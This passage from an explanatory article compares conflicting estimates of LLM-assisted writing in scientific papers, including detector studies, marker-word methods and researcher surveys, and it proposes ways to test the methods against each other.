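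Most of the remaining gap is between Holzwarth and colleagues' 31% for abstracts and Kobak and colleagues' minimum of 13.5%. The unit counted doesn't always explain half the spread, though. Gray also counted whole papers, so the difference between 12% and 52% can come entirely from the methods and the mix of fields.

Some of the other estimates differ because of definitions. For computer science abstracts of early 2024, Liang and colleagues estimated 18% and Geng and Trotta estimated 35% because they modelled different kinds of assistance.

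Estimates conflict most clearly for biomedical papers from 2025. *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that Richard She, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, ran Pangram on thousands of them and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4%. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% involved an LLM. Both figures can be right if, in about five in six of the assisted papers, the LLM's edits were too light for Pangram to flag.

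Light editing could explain much of this gap. In *Nature*'s survey, respondents were 3.5 times as likely to have used AI for editing as for a first draft. If the same ratio applied to the 77% of 2025 papers with some AI assistance, about 22% of papers would have had an AI first draft. That is still well above 12.4%, but the survey is older and its figures are for people rather than papers.

Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because detector studies also disagree with one another. Evanko and Di Natale also used Pangram and flagged 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024, nearly twice She's figure for whole papers published a year later. The cancer journals were more likely to reject manuscripts with AI text before peer review, so published papers should contain less of it. The two studies may also have used different thresholds. Running the detector and the word counts on the same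 papers would show how much disagreement remains.

### When surveys and text agree

Holzwarth and colleagues find it reassuring that their estimates broadly agree with surveys. Over 70% of respondents to Wiley's survey used LLMs for writing in mid-2025, close to the team's estimate of 77% of papers for that year. The growth also matches, since surveys from mid-2023 found 20–27% and the team estimates 19% for that year. This agreement is good evidence that LLM use grew quickly, but it only weakly supports the accuracy of the baseline.

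Surveys and papers measure different things. If researchers who use LLMs do so on half their papers, Wiley's 70% could mean LLM use in 35% of papers with one writer or 88% of those with five, with other papers in between. The surveys from 2024 also vary so much that almost any estimate will be close to one of them. Gray's 12% is near the 8% among medical researchers, Holzwarth and colleagues' 31% for abstracts is near *Nature*'s 28%, and Siler's 36% is near Wiley's 38%.

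A mismatch is also easy to explain away. Holzwarth and colleagues suggest that people use LLMs more than they admit, which would account for a survey figure below their estimate. Self-selection could have explained a figure above it equally well.

A survey and a text-based estimate can agree exactly when both are wrong. Suppose LLMs helped with 60% of papers in 2025, and 60% of researchers used them for writing. Based on pre-2022 text, 84% of unaided papers should contain a marker word, but the real share is 90% because authors have picked up such words from LLMs. If every assisted paper contains one, 96% of all papers do. Holzwarth and colleagues' formula then gives (96 − 84)/(100 − 84), or 75%. If LLM users are also twice as likely as others to answer a survey, they make up 75% of respondents, so both estimates are 15 points too high.

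Two methods with unrelated errors are less likely to agree by chance on how groups of authors differ than on one total, so comparing groups is a stricter test. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to submit AI text. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for the two groups, 37% and 72%, have almost the same ratio. But both methods would exaggerate the difference if authors outside English-speaking countries had picked up more of the LLMs' style in their unaided writing.

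A survey about specific papers would test the baseline more directly. In September 2026, De Bie listed the AI statements in a week of new preprints from two areas of mathematics and contacted some of the authors (*On AI statements in mathematics papers*, 2026). Researchers could take a random sample of papers, ask the authors which sections they had used an LLM on, and run their word counts on the same papers. If the method still estimated substantial LLM use in papers whose authors reported none, either the authors were hiding it or the baseline was wrong. Recordings of some authors writing their next papers would help show which.
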